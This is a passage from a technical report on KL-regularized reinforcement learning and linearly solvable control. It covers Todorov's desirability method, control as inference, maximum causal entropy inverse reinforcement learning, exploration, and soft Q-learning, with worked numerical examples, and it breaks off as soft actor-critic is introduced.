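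Todorov's test case is a machine whose condition runs from 1 to 100, with higher numbers more broken and more expensive to operate. It tends to deteriorate over 50 time steps, and at each step the owner chooses one of ten levels of repair. The policy from the embedding was 0.9% worse than the optimum found by dynamic programming, while a random policy was 64% worse. He had no theoretical bound on the error, so this accuracy may not carry over to other problems.

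The KL divergence in the embedded problem reflects only the differences in cost between actions. Todorov chose the reference so that a repair costing 0.9 more than doing nothing has a divergence exactly 0.9 nats higher. If the price of spare parts changed, the divergences would change too.

Another test was parking a car on a hill, with its position and speed divided into a 101-by-101 grid. The linear method found an equally good policy about 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration, another standard method. Todorov also derived a learning rule, Z-learning, which estimates desirability from observed transitions without knowing P or q in advance. It learns one number for each state, whereas Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, learns one for each combination of state and action. Todorov found that the two converged equally fast on a small grid and that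 Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one. The problems came from the class Z-learning was designed for, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do on other kinds.

### Combining solutions

Because the equation is linear, the sum of two solutions is also a solution. Consider a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end, a cost of 1 per step, and an uncontrolled mouse that steps left or right at random. If the cheese is at the left exit and the right exit is forbidden, the desirabilities of the squares from left to right are 0.191, 0.036 and 0.007. With cheese only on the right, the order is reversed. With cheese at both ends, we can add the two sets before rounding to get 0.197, 0.073 and 0.197.

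When the cheese is only on the left, the mouse in the middle square steps left with probability 0.97, at an information cost of 0.545 nats. With cheese at both ends, it steps at random from the middle and incurs no information cost there, because either direction leads to cheese. Its total cost from the middle also falls by ln 2. Todorov describes this as a preference for error tolerance, since a state's total cost is lower when there are several good ways to proceed from it.

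Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009), gives the general rule. The component tasks must have the same uncontrolled dynamics and the same running state costs, and differ only in their final costs g₁, g₂ and so on. If the new task's final cost g satisfies

exp(−g) = Σ wₖ exp(−gₖ)

for some weights wₖ, then its desirability is Σ wₖ zₖ. The new optimal policy is a mixture of the component policies, and in state s the weight on component k is proportional to wₖ zₖ(s). In the corridor's left square, the policy for cheese on the left has a weight of 0.97, which is also the probability that the mouse will leave by the left exit. With positive weights, this rule builds tasks of the form "reach one or the other", since a final state is good if any component rates it highly. It does not build tasks that require visiting both.

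Todorov applied the rule to a model of a two-joint arm moving in a plane. The joint angles, their speeds and a timer for detecting when the hand had stopped gave about 20 million states. Each state had only about 50 possible successors, so the iteration took about 30 rounds and less than two minutes. He then mixed the policies for two targets. The combined policy reached for one or the other depending on where the hand started, and it could switch targets if something pushed the hand off course. The grid had 51 points for each angle and speed, so a third joint would multiply the number of states by 51², or 2,601. This growth makes the exact method practical only for systems with few variables.

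A small library of components can cover many tasks approximately. In a two-dimensional example with 24,520 interior states, Todorov reproduced the solution well over most of the space with 40 or 70 components. Near the boundary, the approximate desirability sometimes became negative, which does not correspond to any cost. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) uses a two-joint arm and writes the reward for a new task as a weighted combination of subtasks the agent has already learned. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on a matrix inverse, computed from the rewards and a default policy, that gives the optimal values through linear equations. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from linearly solvable problems.

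### Continuous motion and sampled paths

For a system that moves continuously, the KL penalty turns into a familiar charge for effort. Suppose random noise of strength σ pushes a point along a line, and the agent adds a push u. Over a short time h, the uncontrolled change in position is Gaussian with variance hσ². The push shifts its mean by hu and leaves the variance alone. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance:

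(hu)² / (2hσ²) = h u² / (2σ²)

Engineers commonly use a control penalty proportional to u², which here is an information penalty. Todorov shows that as h shrinks to zero, the linear equation for z becomes a linear differential equation. The optimal push is σ² times the slope of log z, so the agent pushes toward higher desirability.

The KL penalty on effort also grows as the noise falls. A push of u = 1 for one second incurs a penalty of 0.5 nats when σ = 1 and 50 nats when σ = 0.1, although it moves the point by the same average distance. The penalties for two machines are therefore comparable only if the machines have similar noise levels. In a machine with no noise, any push would incur an infinite penalty.

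Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005), reached the continuous case independently. His solution is a path integral, meaning an average over all the paths that the system might take. Todorov's discrete version comes from substituting the linear equation into itself again and again:

z(s) = E[ exp( −Σₜ q(sₜ) ) ], where the expectation is over uncontrolled paths from s to a terminal state

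Each path's share of this average is also its probability under the optimal policy. From square A of the chain, the direct route has an uncontrolled probability of 1/4 and a cost of 2. It contributes 0.034 of the total 0.043, so the optimal mouse takes it 78% of the time. The calculation resembles updating a prior with evidence, and the whole problem can be equivalently treated as probabilistic inference.

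The formula lets us estimate z by watching the uncontrolled system, without solving any equations. But uncontrolled paths may almost never reach a distant goal, so the estimate needs very many of them. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, recommend sampling from a better policy and reweighting the paths. This speeds up convergence substantially but requires a model of the uncontrolled dynamics. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces the later methods, including path-integral policy improvement for robot learning and model predictive path integral control, which repeats the calculation as the system moves.

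Kappen also found that the best policy can change in kind at a critical noise level. We can see this by combining two solutions. Suppose the point must end at either +1 or −1, with time τ left and no other costs. Adding the desirabilities for the two targets gives an optimal push at position x of

u = [ tanh( x/(σ²τ) ) − x ] / τ

Near the centre, this push points inward if σ²τ is greater than 1 and outward if it is less. With a lot of noise or a lot of time left, the agent stays near the centre, since noise could undo an early choice. It heads for one of the targets only when the remaining time τ falls below 1/σ².

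*Neural Navigation Functions for Zero-Shot Generalizable Motion Planning* (2026) uses a neural network to learn the coefficients of a continuous desirability equation for moving through a space with walls. Any admissible coefficients correspond to some optimal control problem with noise and quadratic effort, so the network's policy is optimal for the learned costs, which may not be the ones the designer intended.

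### When the method does not apply

The greatest restriction is that the agent must be able to reshape its transitions freely. Suppose a robot's wheels slip on 20% of its moves. In a linearly solvable model, the robot can choose never to slip, for a penalty of ln(1/0.8), or 0.223 nats, per move. A real robot can choose where to steer but not whether its wheels slip. In the continuous case, the agent cannot reshape the noise, but the noise and the control must push in the same directions. This excludes, for example, a car whose engine drives it forward while gusts of wind push it sideways. Todorov considers this a more serious limitation than the fixed form of the penalty.

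When a system moves in discrete steps and Gaussian noise is added to its input, the agent can shift the mean of the next state but cannot reduce its variance. *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces* (Ito and Kashima, 2022) proves that, for such systems, letting the agent freely reshape the distribution of the next state amounts to letting it see each step's noise before choosing its input.

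The remedy is to change the reference. The system is now deterministic, and the reference is the same system driven by random inputs. The agent draws its input at random from a distribution it controls, so it can reproduce or modify the reference without foreseeing anything. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each random input by the desirability of the state it leads to, and the equation for desirability is linear again. For continuous inputs, the proof requires as many inputs as state variables and a one-to-one relation between input and next state. The approach also leaves out outside disturbances, because all the randomness comes from the agent.

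For a linear system with quadratic costs, the average input under this policy equals that of the standard linear-quadratic controller, and the policy adds Gaussian noise to it. Ito and Kashima also tested the method on a cart balancing a pole, using 21 possible forces and estimating desirability from 5,000 sampled paths. The policy kept the pole near upright, but the cart kept wandering around its target because the policy was random.

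*Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) obtains a linear equation in the same way, from deterministic transitions and a KL penalty on actions. It keeps the KL penalty's weight, α, explicit by defining desirability as exp(−v/α), in this report's notation. The usual objective, with its penalty on actions, therefore has a linear solution in the case of deterministic transitions.

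Discounting also breaks the linearity. Many reinforcement-learning methods multiply future costs by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. In the agent's minimization, γv(s′) then replaces v(s′), and since exp(−γv) is z^γ, the equation becomes z = exp(−q)Pz^γ. Todorov observed that iteration still converges quickly, but adding solutions no longer gives another solution, and a single linear solve is not enough. Problems with a fixed number of steps, a terminal state or an average cost per step remain linear.

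Dvijotham and Todorov generalize the KL penalty to the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL, and still obtain linear equations for agents that avoid or seek risk. In an example from their *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, a vehicle can climb a high, steep hill or a lower, gentler one. The KL agent divides its time roughly evenly between them, the risk-averse agent prefers the gentle hill, and the risk-seeking agent prefers the steep one.

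### Inferring costs from behaviour

We can also use the formula for the optimal policy to infer costs from observed behavior. Dividing π⋆(s′|s) by p(s′|s) gives the desirability z(s′) up to a factor that depends only on s. With enough observed transitions, we can recover z, and then q from the linear equation. Todorov formulates this inference as a convex optimization problem, which avoids the usual method of repeatedly guessing a cost, solving for the best policy and comparing it with the data. He tested it on the car, using 20 transitions from each state under the optimal policy. The method could not infer the cost to go in states where no observed transition ended.

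This inference assumes that the behaviour is optimal for some state costs, which may be impossible to refute on a small problem. Suppose the mouse on the chain moves from A to B only 10% of the time, and from B to the goal only 10% of the time. Solving backward gives z(A) = 9 and z(B) = 1, with state costs of −0.59 at A and 1.61 at B. The calculation therefore treats a mouse that avoids the goal as behaving optimally and enjoying being at A. On this chain, the same calculation finds state costs that make any policy optimal, provided the policy gives both moves a positive probability in each square.

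Larger problems can let us test whether a policy is optimal. If two states both lead to the same pair of successors, the policy must imply the same ratio of the successors' desirabilities from either state. Otherwise, it is not optimal for any state costs under the assumed dynamics and KL penalty weight.

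## Deriving the penalty from probabilistic inference

The soft-optimal policy for a single choice has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy π0 acts as a prior over actions, exp(r(a)/α) acts as the likelihood of some observation, and dividing by Z makes their products sum to one. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) makes that observation explicit and extends the model to many steps. The KL penalty then follows from a standard approximation in statistics.

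### Optimality variables

The model starts with an agent that draws its actions from π0 in an environment with transition probabilities P. At each step it adds a binary variable O, which equals 1 with probability

p(O = 1 | s,a) = exp( (r(s,a) − r_max)/α )

Subtracting the highest reward, r_max, keeps the probability at or below one and has no other effect in an episode of fixed length. Levine reads O = 1 as the statement that the step was optimal. Solving the control problem means supposing that O = 1 at every step and asking what the agent must have done. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is then proportional to

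p(s₁) Πₜ π0(aₜ|sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) exp( r(sₜ,aₜ)/α )

For the mouse at α = 1.443, O = 1 has probability 1 after a step toward the cheese and 1/4 after a step away. With a fair prior, conditioning on O = 1 gives a mouse that steps toward the cheese 80% of the time. Calling O = 1 "optimal" is misleading, because a step away is never optimal when the cheese's location is known, yet it still has a 20% probability given O = 1. O = 1 is better understood as passing a random test that actions with higher rewards are more likely to pass, which is the same as the acceptance test in the search procedure of Ortega and colleagues.

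To find the policy over many steps, we work backward. Let m(s) be the probability that every remaining step passes when the agent starts in s and acts from the prior, and let m(s,a) be the same probability when its first action is a. Bayes' rule gives the conditioned policy as π0(a|s) m(s,a)/m(s). Levine takes logarithms, defining V(s) = α log m(s) and Q(s,a) = α log m(s,a), which turns these probabilities into values. If each action leads to a single next state s′, then, leaving out the constant r_max,

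Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

This is the ordinary Bellman recursion, except that V(s) averages exp(Q/α) over the prior instead of taking the maximum of Q over actions.

When the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is known, conditioning gives exactly the soft-optimal policy. We can treat a whole trajectory as a single choice, with its total reward as the reward and its probability under π0 as the reference probability. The one-step formula then gives the conditioned distribution over trajectories. A policy can produce this distribution because the agent's actions fully determine the trajectory. The KL divergence between the policy's trajectory distribution and π0's equals the expected sum of the per-step KL divergences.

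### Assuming good luck

When the environment is random, the conditioning applies to its randomness as well as to the agent's actions. The backward calculation becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + α log E[ exp( V(s′)/α ) ]

The average of exponentials gives most of its weight to the best outcomes, so one very good next state can outweigh several bad ones. Levine warns that an agent acting on these values may take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward.

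Suppose α = 1 and the reference is a fair choice between two actions. The safe action has a reward of 1. The gamble has a reward of +2 or −2 with equal chance, so its expected reward is 0. The safe action has weight e, or 2.718, while the gamble has weight (e² + e⁻²)/2, or 3.762. Under exact conditioning, the probability of the gamble is therefore 3.762/6.480, or 0.58.

Given that the agent gambled and passed the test, it won with probability 0.98. The calculation changes the odds of the gamble as if the agent could choose them, and penalizes this change at the same rate as a change in behaviour. Raising the probability of winning from 50% to 98% adds a penalty of 0.60 nats and raises the gamble's expected reward to 1.93. The net value is 1.33, which is higher than the safe action's 1. The slipping robot in Todorov's framework had the same unrealistic control over chance.

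Lowering α makes this worse. At α = 0.1, exact conditioning picks the gamble more than 99.9% of the time, even though a weaker penalty should bring the policy closer to maximizing return. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) points out that exponentiating realized returns and then averaging, as exact conditioning does, gives the entropic risk measure. Some researchers choose this objective to control an agent's attitude to risk, but anyone who uses exact conditioning in a random environment gets a risk-seeking agent, whether or not they intended to.

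### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's correction is to let the inference change the policy and nothing else. It uses variational inference, which replaces an exact posterior with the closest distribution in a restricted family. For any distribution q over trajectories τ,

log p(O = 1 throughout) ≥ E_q[ log p(τ, O = 1 throughout) − log q(τ) ]

The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence of q from the exact posterior, so raising the right side brings q closer to it. Now restrict q to the trajectories that some policy π produces in the real environment. The probabilities of the starting state and of every transition appear in both logarithms and cancel. Multiplying what is left by α gives, up to a constant,

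J(π) − α E[ Σₜ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π0(·|sₜ) ) ]

This is the objective of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. The soft-optimal policy produces real trajectories as close as possible to those of an agent that passed every test, including the tests it passed by luck.

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) describes what happens without this restriction when the transition probabilities are themselves uncertain. A common approximation, which treats the transition probabilities and the trajectory as independent, again tilts the dynamics toward valuable next states. Variational inference therefore removes the error only if the approximation also leaves the dynamics unchanged.

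In the gamble, the corrected method compares expected rewards of 1 and 0, so it picks the safe action with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73:

| Policy at α = 1 | Chance of gambling | Return | Information cost (nats) | Return minus α times cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Exact conditioning | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.013 | 0.41 |
| Dynamics held fixed | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.111 | 0.62 |

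Exact conditioning pays a positive information cost to earn less than the reference policy earns for nothing.

For problems with several steps, we again work backward. The last step is a one-step problem, and its best attainable value in state s is α log Σ π0(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/α). One step earlier, each action brings its own reward plus the average of these values over the next states. Repeating the argument gives the soft Bellman equations:

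Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = α log Σₐ π0(a|s) exp( Q(s,a)/α )

π⋆(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/α )

The only change from exact conditioning is that E[V(s′)] replaces α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)]. As α approaches zero, V(s) approaches the maximum of Q over the actions that the reference allows, and the equations become the ordinary Bellman equations. The linear equations of the previous section hold under exact conditioning but not after this correction. To include discounting, Levine treats a discount factor γ as a chance of 1 − γ that the episode ends after each step, so E[V(s′)] becomes γE[V(s′)].

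The value V(s) includes future KL penalties. Suppose the mouse first chooses between a crumb worth 0.8 and a room that contains the safe action and the gamble. A return-maximizing mouse enters the room and takes the safe reward of 1. But at α = 1 the room's soft value is only 0.62, because the mouse will sometimes gamble there and will incur a penalty for favoring the safe action. The soft-optimal mouse therefore enters 46% of the time. Under exact conditioning the room is worth 1.18, and the mouse enters 59% of the time. A soft-optimal policy can thus avoid a place with a higher attainable reward because choosing the best action there reliably would incur too large a penalty.

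### Explaining observed behaviour

The same equations also come from work on explaining what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations, and in 2010 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum causal entropy as the model of the expert. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that this model suits human experts because it treats mistakes as random and makes those that lose more reward less likely. A model of a perfect expert gives every mistake probability zero, so a single mistake refutes it.

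The analyst chooses features φ(s,a), such as distance travelled or collisions, and averages their totals over the demonstrations. Many policies match these averages. Ziebart's method selects the one with the highest causal entropy, the sum over steps of the entropy of the action given the current state. Matching each average is a constraint, and the constraints' Lagrange multipliers act as the weights θ of a reward θ·φ(s,a). The resulting policy is soft-optimal for this reward with a uniform reference and α = 1. To fit the weights, a program solves the soft Bellman equations, compares the policy's average feature totals with those of the demonstrations, adjusts the weights, and repeats.

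Suppose we watch the mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time and record one feature, +1 when it reaches the cheese and −1 when it misses. The feature averages 0.6, and a weight of ln 2 reproduces that average. MacDermott and colleagues found the same value for this mouse's inverse temperature. Their measure of goal-directedness, MEG, adapts Ziebart's model.

"Causal" means that each action depends only on what the agent could know when it acted. Maximizing the entropy of the whole trajectory instead would also reward randomness in the environment, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". The gamble would earn a bonus of ln 2 for its uncertain outcome, and the predicted chance of gambling would rise from 0.27 to 0.42. Ziebart's earlier model (2008) also had trouble with random environments. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse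 Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that this model and the later causal model coincide when the dynamics are deterministic.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) acknowledges that many rewards can fit the same demonstrations. Which of them the method returns depends on the features the analyst lists. If a mouse always goes left, the cheese feature gets a weight of zero, while a feature for ending up on the left would get a weight that grows without limit.

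### Not knowing the environment

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the probability of every outcome. In most reinforcement learning it has to learn these probabilities, sometimes by trying an action to find out what it does. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that the inference model leaves out this need to explore. Its "posterior" accounts for the rewards the agent expects, but not for how uncertain the agent is about them.

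Their example uses the same rewards as the gamble. One action always gives a reward of 1. A second gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent initially considers the two equally likely. All the others give slightly less than 1. Over many episodes, the agent should try the second action once, since a bad result means a single loss of 3 relative to the first action, while a good result gains it 1 in every later episode. O'Donoghue and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward lost relative to an agent that knew the second action's reward from the start. The best plan has an expected regret of 1.5.

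Soft Q-learning, which applies the soft Bellman equations to estimated rewards, uses only the second action's expected reward, which is 0. With ten actions and α = 1, it tries the action in about 4% of episodes. At α = 0.1, it would take about 200,000 episodes on average to try it once. Adding more mediocre actions lengthens the delay, because each one takes some of the probability. The penalty keeps the policy random, but the probability of each action depends on its estimated value and not on how much the agent could learn by trying it.

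O'Donoghue and colleagues compare two methods that do take account of ignorance. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs and acts optimally for it throughout an episode. Its expected regret is 2. K-learning averages exp(Q/α) over the agent's beliefs about Q, and its regret is at most about 2.2. This average gives the uncertain action a weight of 3.762 at α = 1, as in the gamble. Here the optimism is useful because the unknown reward stays the same, so trying the action once reveals it, whereas a good result in the gamble doesn't help predict the next one. In general, K-learning gives each action a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience of it.

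The difference grows when exploration takes several coordinated steps. In a test called DeepSea, the agent moves down a square grid, going left or right at each step. Each move right gives a small negative reward, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent finds it only by going right every time. Thompson sampling and K-learning handled large grids, but soft Q-learning did not, and versions with neural networks showed the same pattern. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that methods based on the inference model perform very well where exploration is not the main difficulty.

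*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) sets out what a full treatment would involve. It replaces the invented test with a real event, namely that the optimal policy for the true environment visits a given state and takes a given action there. The agent's beliefs about the environment determine the probability of this event.

Tarbouriech and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states. Moving right has a tiny cost, leaving the chain is free, and the last state pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. The only sensible plans are to leave at once or to go all the way. The probability that moving right is optimal is 0.5 in every state, but an agent that samples from this probability afresh at each step reaches the end of a 20-state chain only about once in 524,000 episodes. Their method also conditions on the agent's earlier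 actions having been optimal. Moving right is optimal only if the end pays +1, so after one move right the agent continues with certainty. It takes two episodes on average to reach the end.

Computing these probabilities is usually intractable, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with a method called VAPOR. Let λ(s,a) be the probability of visiting state s and taking action a at a given step, and let σ(s,a) measure the agent's uncertainty about the reward there. VAPOR chooses the visiting probabilities that maximize

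Σ λ(s,a) ( E[r(s,a)] + σ(s,a) √(−2 log λ(s,a)) )

The second term favours spreading visits only over places where the agent is still unsure. On large DeepSea grids, VAPOR learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version for neural networks matched a standard agent's best score in about half as many frames. It needed about two thirds as many frames as the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus.

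In the simplified version, the entropy term disappears as the agent becomes certain about the environment, but a soft-optimal policy with fixed α stays random however much the agent knows. Randomness in such a policy therefore doesn't mean the agent is unsure what to do, and a low information cost doesn't mean it is still learning.

The optimality variables themselves are compatible with exploration if the model includes the agent's uncertainty. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) applies them to choosing between options whose hidden payoffs drift over time. Conditioning on future optimality shifts the agent's beliefs toward favourable hidden states, which makes it explore without a separate bonus. Conditioning also lets the agent score each option separately, which the usual formulation does not allow.

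### Inference over whole policies

Tolpin instead treats the policy itself as the unknown. Each deterministic policy receives a probability proportional to exp(J(π)), relative to a uniform base measure over such policies. The calculation averages over the environment's randomness before exponentiating, which avoids the good-luck error without restricting the dynamics. For a single choice, it agrees with the soft Bellman equations and also gives the safe action a probability of 0.73 against the gamble.

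The two approaches give different results when the agent can return to a state. In Tolpin's example, one action ends the episode with a reward of 1. The other, waiting, gives no reward and has an even chance of ending the episode or returning the agent to the same choice. A deterministic policy that waits once will wait every time, so its return is 0. The policy that takes the reward therefore has probability e/(1 + e), or 0.73. An agent with an entropy bonus draws a new action at each visit. It takes the reward with probability 0.55, because waiting leaves it a chance to take the reward later.

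Part of this difference comes from using an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. The bonus can add as much as ln 2 at every decision, which favors longer episodes even when they bring no extra reward. With a KL penalty against a fair choice, the probability of taking the reward is 0.65. The bonus and the penalty differ only by a constant per step, but this constant matters whenever the policy can affect the number of steps.

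Choosing among policies also changes what the penalty measures. By the one-step formula, Tolpin's distribution maximizes average return minus its KL divergence from the base measure over policies. This divergence is 0.111 nats in the example and is subtracted once, however often the agent revisits a state. The usual information penalty counts the same preference at every visit.

Tolpin's experiments show that sampling can reintroduce the good-luck error. His algorithm runs ten candidate policies side by side and repeatedly copies the successful ones. If random events are drawn separately for each candidate, a lucky one can replace a better one, so he gives the same outcome to candidates that take the same action in the same situation. He tested this in a small slippery grid with a goal and a swamp, where the agent should first step away from the swamp. It mostly did so with shared outcomes,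 but often took a riskier direction with separate ones.

*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, a review from Princeton (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026), places all this in a wider family of problems. Control, inference and thermodynamics each minimize something like a free energy, which in physics is average energy minus temperature times entropy. If we treat negative reward as energy and α as temperature, and the reference is uniform, the KL-regularized objective is the negative of a free energy, up to a constant. Blumenthal and colleagues describe the link between inference and equilibrium thermodynamics as heuristic. It lets each field borrow the others' methods, but it does not make a policy's KL divergence, in nats, a measure of physical work.

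### The prior and the goal

In the inference reading, the KL term measures how quickly an observer could tell whether a mouse is following π or the reference π0. Each action shifts the log-odds between the two, and if the mouse is following π, the average shift per step toward π is the KL divergence of π from π0. Starting from even odds, the observer needs about 3 nats to reach odds of 20 to 1. For the 80% mouse, at 0.193 nats per step, this takes about 16 steps on average. If π is instead to go left every time, the odds pass 20 to 1 in five steps. This evidence shows only that the mouse is not following the reference.

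The derivation also works for any prior. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) lists a uniform prior over actions as an additional assumption and mentions learned priors as an alternative. *Follow the Winners* (2026) draws on the same framework for language-model fine-tuning, where the prior is usually a pretrained model that already has many behavioural tendencies. Bayes' rule describes how to update such a prior, whether or not it already favours some outcome.

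Levine shows that the prior and the reward are interchangeable. Using π0 with reward r gives the same policy as using a uniform prior with reward r + α log π0, so we can assume a uniform prior when we only want to find the policy. The policy's KL divergence from the prior, however, depends on how we divide the description between prior and reward. Suppose α = 1.443 and the mouse gets a reward of +1 for stepping toward the cheese and −1 for stepping away. With a uniform prior, it steps toward the cheese 80% of the time, and the divergence is 0.193 nats. A prior that already steps toward the cheese 80% of the time gives the same behavior with no reward, and the divergence is zero because the pursuit of the cheese is entirely in the prior.

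## Training deep networks with an entropy bonus

For systems too large for the exact methods, deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to estimate values and choose actions from sampled experience. Its best-known KL-regularized methods add a bonus for the policy's entropy to the reward instead of using an explicit reference policy. Researchers call this maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

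Up to a constant, the bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference u. With k actions and an episode of T steps,

J(π) + α E[ Σₜ H(π(·|sₜ)) ] = J(π) − α E[ Σₜ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ u ) ] + α E[T] log k

The last term matters only if the policy can change the episode's length, as Tolpin's waiting agent could. For continuous actions, such as motor torques, log k becomes the logarithm of the volume of the action range.

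### G-learning

Q-learning moves its estimate of Q(s,a) toward the reward plus the highest estimated value in the next state. When the estimates are noisy, the highest one is often an overestimate. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overvalued the item.

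Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, but the estimate of each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The higher estimate averages 1.25, which overstates the better action's value of 1. If the reference policy π0 gives both actions equal probability, the mean estimate under it averages 0.5, which is too low. The soft value α log Σ π0(a) exp(Q(a)/α) lies between the two, averaging 0.80 at α = 1 and almost exactly 1 at α = 0.39.

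G-learning uses this soft value in place of the maximum. Fox and colleagues write it for costs. For rewards, with learning rate η, the update after each step is

G(s,a) ← (1 − η) G(s,a) + η [ r + γ α log Σ π0(a′|s′) exp( G(s′,a′)/α ) ]

where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The algorithm starts with a high α, so that early updates mostly average over the reference, and lowers it as the estimates improve. Fox and colleagues prove that some price keeps each update unbiased, but finding it would require knowing the best action already. In practice they make 1/α grow in proportion to the number of steps and pick the rate from five preliminary runs.

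In tests on an 8-by-8 grid with walls and random slips, G-learning approached the optimal values and policy faster than Q-learning and several methods designed to correct Q-learning's bias when the cost of each step was also noisy. A method that always averaged over the uniform reference beat Q-learning at first but later fell behind, which supports lowering α gradually.

In another test, the shortest route ran along the edge of a cliff. The agent received a penalty of 1 for each step and 5 for each fall, and it took a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning soon learned the short route but kept falling off when it explored. G-learning kept further from the edge early in training, because walking safely beside the cliff requires ruling out one direction, which carries a high information penalty.

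Because α falls toward zero, the final policy's KL divergence from uniform doesn't reflect any lasting trade-off between return and information, even though the penalty shaped training throughout.

### Soft Q-learning

With continuous actions, the sum in the soft value becomes an integral, and drawing an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α) becomes difficult. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, handle both problems by sampling. Their algorithm, soft Q-learning, applies the soft Bellman equations with neural networks:

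1. Feed the current state and some random noise into a sampling network, take the action it outputs, and store the state, action, reward and next state in a replay memory.
2. Draw a batch from the memory. For each next state s′, sample several actions a′ from a known distribution q, and estimate V(s′) as α times the logarithm of the average of exp(Q(s′,a′)/α)/q(a′).
3. Adjust the Q network to bring Q(s,a) closer to r + γV(s′).
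4. Adjust the sampling network so that its actions follow exp(Q/α) more closely.
5. At intervals, copy the Q network into a second network, which supplies the values in step 2. This keeps the targets from shifting with every update.

Step 4 uses Stein variational gradient descent, which moves each sampled action toward higher values of Q and away from nearby samples. α sets the strength of this repulsion. Without it, the samples would gather at a peak of Q, and the algorithm would closely resemble DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an earlier method that learns a single action for each state.

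The original experiments, now mainly of historical interest, compared soft Q-learning with DDPG. In one, a point could move to any of four equally good goals. Soft Q-learning learned to reach all four, while DDPG learned to reach only one. In another, a simulated snake earned reward for speed in either direction, with a large extra reward beyond a finish line on one side. Every soft Q-learning run ended up swimming toward the finish line, compared with 80% of the DDPG runs. In a maze where one of two similar passages was blocked, every soft Q-learning run found the open passage, compared with 60% of the DDPG runs.

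Haarnoja and colleagues also used an entropy bonus to train a four-legged robot to run in any direction, then fine-tuned it in hallways. It learned faster there than a robot trained from scratch with DDPG. Pretraining with DDPG helped little, because the pretrained robot had already settled on one arbitrary direction. An entropy bonus can thus preserve behaviours that are unnecessary for the training task but necessary for a later one.

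### The link to policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly to raise the objective, whereas soft Q-learning fits values and derives the policy from them. For the expected update, the two amount to nearly the same thing. Since π = π0 exp((Q − V)/α), we can write

Q(s,a) = V(s) + α log( π(a|s)/π0(a|s) )

Let y be the target for Q, held fixed, and let the loss be ½(Q − y)². If the actions come from the current policy, substituting for Q gives the average gradient of the loss in a state as

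−α E[ ( y − α log(π/π0) ) ∇log π ] + (V − V̂) ∇V, with V̂ = E[y] − α KL(π‖π0)

The expectation in the first term is the policy gradient of E[y] − α KL(π‖π0). Gradient descent on the loss therefore moves the policy up this gradient, scaled by α. The second term moves V toward its estimate V̂, as in policy-gradient methods with a value network.

We can check this with the mouse example. Suppose the mouse knows where the cheese is, both its Q-values start at 0, and it learns them separately. The targets are +1 for stepping toward the cheese and −1 for stepping away. A fair policy takes each action half the time, so the expected update raises the Q-value for stepping toward the cheese at a rate of 0.5 and lowers the other at the same rate. The policy gradient with respect to the Q-value for stepping toward the cheese is 0.5/α, which also gives 0.5 when multiplied by α. V already equals its estimate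 of 0, so the second term is zero.

Haarnoja and colleagues show that the soft Q-learning and policy gradient updates correspond closely, and they note a similar derivation in concurrent work by John Schulman and colleagues (2017). The updates are equal only when the actions come from the current policy. A replay memory also contains actions from older policies, so a practical soft Q-learner follows the policy gradient only approximately.

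### Soft actor-critic

Soft Q-learning's sampling network has to approximate a distribution that may have a complicated shape. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced a simpler method that trains a policy network, the actor, alongside a Q network, the critic. The critic estimates the value of the current policy, instead of going directly for the optimal value. A later paper from the same year, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, added automatic adjustment of α, which they call the temperature. That version works as follows:

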